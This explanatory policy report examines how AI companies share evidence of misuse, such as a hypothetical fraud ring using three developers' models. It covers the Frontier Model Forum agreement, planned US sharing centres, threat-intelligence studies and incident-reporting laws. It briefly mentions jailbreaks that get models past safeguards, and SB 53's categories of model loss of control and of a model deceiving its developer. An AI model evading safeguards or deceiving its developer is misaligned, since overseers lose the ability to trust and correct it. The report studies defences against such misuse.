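On this evidence, none of the companies has a good reason to ban anyone. Suppose there are 10,000 honest customers for every fraudster, and each kind of request is 30 times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers. Each company's evidence then multiplies the odds of fraud by 30:

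| Evidence considered | Odds of fraud | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| One company's | 30 to 10,000 | 0.3% |
| Two companies' | 900 to 10,000 | 8% |
| All three companies' | 27,000 to 10,000 | 73% |

The calculation exaggerates the benefit of pooling because the three pieces of evidence aren't independent. Real builders also need websites and send invoices. Pooling also requires the companies to know that the three accounts belong to the same customer. Here they could find out, because the group registered all three with email addresses at the fake builder's domain.

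B catches the group when one member pastes in a council's angry reply and asks how to stall. If B sends the website's address to A and C that day, A and C can find the group's other two accounts within hours. A can then share the list of councils the group planned to approach next, which B never had, and somebody can warn those councils.

Suppose instead that B bans the account, tells nobody and publishes a case study four months later. By then the fraudsters have had to replace only one of their three models. They have probably replaced the website too. If such sites last 30 days on average, only about 2% are still in use after 120 days. Councils that haven't noticed their losses can still use the report to search their old emails, and A and C can use it to search their old logs. The public also learns that B's model wrote the emails, which it would not have learned from a private warning.

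### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which leading developers work together on safety. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks from the most advanced models, after about a year of defining its scope with their lawyers and experts. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

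The agreement covers three subjects:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards
- threats to the models themselves, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to them or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks

The council fraud fits this list poorly. B could share any wording that got past its model's refusals, but the Forum defines threats as those directed at AI models, and the fraudsters are targeting a council. The agreement may therefore not cover the address of the fake builder's website or much of the evidence from OpenAI's influence cases. The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that members would get useful information and keep taking part. That is reasonable for the most serious risks, but information about the scams and propaganda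 that fill most misuse reports has to be shared through other channels.

Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and profiling threat actors. Warning a victim isn't on the published list, though the full agreement may allow it.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Forum, reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts in biology and hacking that have both harmful and legitimate uses. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, an online article that cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April to share ways of detecting distillation, which means training one model on another's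 outputs. This suggests that rivals can cooperate when their own products are at stake, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so to protect a council.

Outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. The Forum wrote in May 2026 that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but didn't report how many items members shared or how long they took to share them. The text of the agreement isn't public either. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, pointed out that readers therefore can't tell how anyone enforces it, "if at all". The Forum could publish the number of warnings, the median delay and the number of safeguards that members changed as a result without helping an attacker.

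### Direct warnings

Companies also warn one another directly. Microsoft reported hackers' accounts to OpenAI in 2024, OpenAI gave Meta information about the Burke Institute, and Anthropic told the affected AI labs about the platform that resold access to Claude. These warnings can include details that the Forum's agreement doesn't cover, and two companies can arrange them in an afternoon.

However, the sender has to know whom to warn. In the council case, B does not know that the group also uses A and C, so it would have to contact every company whose model the fraudsters might use. This problem is the best argument for a common channel.

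Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee that many developers also have voluntary channels with the US government, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Meserole, 2026). Developers can use these channels to warn the police or an intelligence agency, but there is no public record of how often they use them for misuse cases.

### The planned American sharing centre

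Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which companies exchange warnings about attacks. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called for one for AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to set it up.

The AI information-sharing centre does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. In February, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July, Hersman still argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) for a centre that would bring together information on AI threats.

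The government has since started two other projects. One is Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026 to collect reports of software flaws from government and industry and help decide which to fix first. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that officials hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data. Anthropic had promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence, but Gold Eagle is for software flaws, so a list of fraudsters' accounts wouldn't belong there.

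The second project is the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that President Trump announced in October. It will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA, the agency with the most experience of this work, isn't part of it. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. On 12 November the task force discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but it adopted no rule, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a Reuters report.

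Experts also disagree about whether AI needs its own centre. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that the Department of Homeland Security establish one so that leading developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating institutions from scratch. Both represent organisations that a new centre might compete with, but their argument is still a good one for warning victims, because hospitals and banks already belong to centres that could pass on a developer's warning the same day. It is less convincing for warning other AI companies, many of which belong to neither the Forum nor an existing centre that handles this kind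 of evidence.

A third proposal would add AI to the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the US government recognises. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the proposal came from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants CISA put in charge. AI companies could then receive tailored threat intelligence, often free. But Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that agencies would fight over who should lead.

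### Whether shared indicators help

Nobody has published a measurement of what sharing between AI companies achieves. The closest evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, where companies have exchanged and sold lists of hostile servers, websites and files for years.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li et al., 2019) compared 47 lists of suspicious internet addresses and eight lists of malware fingerprints from public and commercial sources. It measured how much the lists overlapped, how quickly each one added new threats and how many known threats it missed. Most lists had little in common, even when they were meant to cover the same kind of threat. Together, the lists included only about 2% of the computers seen scanning a large block of unused addresses, where nearly all incoming traffic is unwanted. Many of those scanners may have been harmless or short-lived, so the figure may overstate how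 much danger the lists missed.

Paying for threat intelligence doesn't solve the problem. In *A Different Cup of TI?*, Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared lists from two leading commercial vendors and four large free sources, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 threat actors that both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both lists. When an indicator did appear in both, the second vendor listed it about a month after the first.

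The vendors' lists may overlap little because each vendor sees a different part of an attacker's activity, in which case pooling would help a great deal, or because many entries are doubtful. The month's delay supports the first explanation for at least some indicators, since the slower vendor eventually reached the same conclusion. A, B and C are in a similar position, because each has records the others can't see.

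Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. These professionals worried more about wasting their analysts' time than about missing threats, and they valued information that fitted their work. An AI company may therefore help its rivals more by sending 20 addresses with a paragraph on what the actor was trying to do than by sending 10,000 with no explanation.

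A third study, *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022), tracked the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a community of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared information freely and published a list of malicious websites. The coalition automatically checked each site against VirusTotal before adding it, which kept mistakes low but excluded many of the sites that volunteers had submitted. The list ended up containing mostly ordinary phishing and other abuse that the industry already tracked, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of it concerned COVID-19.

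The COVID-19 sites were a small part of the coalition's list, but the most useful. Existing detection systems had already detected 25.1% of them when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% for the list as a whole. The community therefore added most where its members had something specific to contribute. AI companies should expect the same and be careful about requiring outside confirmation before they share. For example, VirusTotal would have had no record of the fake builder's website on the day B discovered it.

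None of these studies counted attacks that sharing prevented. They are good evidence that separate collections miss most of what others have found, but they can't show how many organisations would have acted on a fuller collection.

### What companies must report by law

California, New York and the European Union all have rules on reporting serious incidents involving advanced AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the two state laws as substantially identical in text, although their deadlines differ. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI binds only companies that sign it, but other developers of the most advanced models must still show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

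| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
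| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | Annual report from the new office | No routine publication of incident reports |

Under the EU code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. These deadlines apply to a first report, and fuller reports follow.

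Very little of the misuse that developers publish would trigger a report in California. SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- actual harm from a catastrophic risk
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

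The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. At $80,000 per council, the fraudsters would have to steal from 12,500 councils to reach $1 billion, and even then the thefts might not count as a single incident.

More serious cases could also fall below the threshold for reporting. GTG-1002 broke into only a handful of organisations, and Anthropic reported no damage on that scale. The scientists in the chikungunya case had caused no known harm, although their research was worrying. Even if SB 53 had been in force for both cases, it probably wouldn't have required a report of either. The EU code might have covered GTG-1002 as a serious cybersecurity breach, although that depends on how much damage the spies did and how directly Claude caused it.

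Narrow definitions are well justified because they keep officials from receiving too many reports to review. The invented developer in the payroll case banned 4,100 accounts for fraud in a quarter. If the law required a report on each one, officials would receive about 45 a day from that company alone and might miss an important one. The Forum recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and less serious events, and precise thresholds for compulsory reports. Its members would have to write those reports, so they have an interest in keeping the thresholds high, but too many reports would still be a problem for officials.

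A company can discover hundreds of scams, several spy groups and a worrying biology project, and have no legal duty to report most of them to anyone. Voluntary case studies therefore don't duplicate information that governments already get. Legislators could require quarterly totals for each type of misuse, which would give governments more information without overwhelming officials.

### Why companies hold back

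Companies worry that what they share will be used against them. The Forum warned that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors, and that they will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. To ease this worry, lawmakers could bar regulators from using a shared warning as evidence against the company that sent it. But they shouldn't let a company escape a duty to report a serious incident by discussing it with rivals first.

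In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permits private companies to exchange indicators of cyber threats with one another or with the federal government, and shields them from lawsuits over specified monitoring and sharing. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend it until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

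Renewing the act would leave some gaps for AI companies. It was written for attacks on computer systems, so it covers the address of a server that steals passwords much more clearly than the identity of an invented journalist. Another channel has weakened. The Department of Homeland Security has revived a council for infrastructure operators without the liability protections its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

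Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle than companies suggest. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to break antitrust law, and the 2015 act includes an antitrust exemption. Meserole nevertheless asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control rules. Joint bans are a greater concern. If B wrongly bans a real builder and five rivals copy the decision, the builder loses access to most of the best models at once and may never learn why. Each company should check its own records before banning anyone another company has reported.

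The builder also has an interest in privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, families and employers, and few expect one company to pass that information to another. If B shared the details of every customer who made any one of the suspicious requests in the council example, about 997 in every 1,000 would be innocent. B should therefore wait until it has much stronger evidence, such as the council's angry reply, and then send the website's address without the conversation. The 2015 act already requires companies to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat.

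Companies could also compare encrypted lists of suspicious accounts, using methods that reveal only the entries they have in common. This would let B discover that it shares a customer with A and C without showing them the rest of its list. It would fail if the fraudsters used a different email address at each company, which is easy to do.

Some developers don't take part in these exchanges. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers aren't members of the Forum. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier companies but hasn't named any. A small developer may lack staff to handle confidential warnings, and an American company may fear breaking export rules by sending technical details to a Chinese one. Rivals may also suspect that a foreign developer would pass sensitive information to its government. These are reasons to limit what excluded developers receive, but those developers still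 need some warnings, because fraudsters can switch to any model that still has the same weakness.

Downloadable models are harder to deal with because their developers have no records of what people do with copies they run on their own computers, so the developers can neither contribute cases nor ban anyone. Meserole stressed the danger of openly released models that have acquired a stronger model's abilities through distillation but not its safeguards. Companies that host downloadable models for others can do more than the developers, since they control the accounts. Hugging Face, for example, could have been told to look for the stolen credentials behind PROMPTSTEAL.

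### Private exchange or publication

If the only aim were to stop a particular operation, private exchange would nearly always be better than publication. It's faster, it can include exact prompts and account details, and copycats don't see it. Companies may also be more candid in private. The forum commenter who complained about the unpublished agreement also suggested that lawyers and press officers would approve sharing sensitive safety research with other labs more readily than publishing it.

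A supporter of private exchange could add that public reports do little to hold companies to account, because the company chooses the cases, describes its own conduct and keeps the logs. In November 2025, Anthropic gave its partners more to check by sharing indicators privately than it gave everyone else in its public report. On this view, confidential reports to a regulator would do more to hold companies to account than polished reports for journalists.

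But confidential channels have a similar weakness. Members of the Forum may notice that another member responds slowly, yet they depend on its warnings and have agreed to use what they learn only for safety and security. Regulators will hear about rare disasters but little about ordinary misuse, and voters will then see annual summaries that name no company. Daws (2026) reported in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* that New York has launched a research centre to test advanced AI systems independently. Tests of a model, however, can't reveal how its developer handled a past case of fraud.

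Publication can expose errors that a small group might have missed, such as OpenAI's overestimate of the reach of "Stop News". It also lets those outside the group use a finding, including councils that don't belong to a sharing centre and developers that the Forum hasn't invited.

The strongest reason to keep a case entirely private is that publishing it may discourage the next warning. If B's report names C as the company whose model built the fake website, C may stop answering B's messages. Anthropic didn't name the model that received the biology requests Claude refused, which may have protected such a relationship. The omission also left that model's customers unable to ask what its developer had done.

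Much of the conflict disappears if B waits for C to act and then reports the dates. Suppose B writes that it warned two other companies on 12 March, that one closed the account the next day and that the other took until June. These details don't help a copycat. B can leave C's name out of the report, but a journalist would then know to ask every large developer whether it was the one that took three months.
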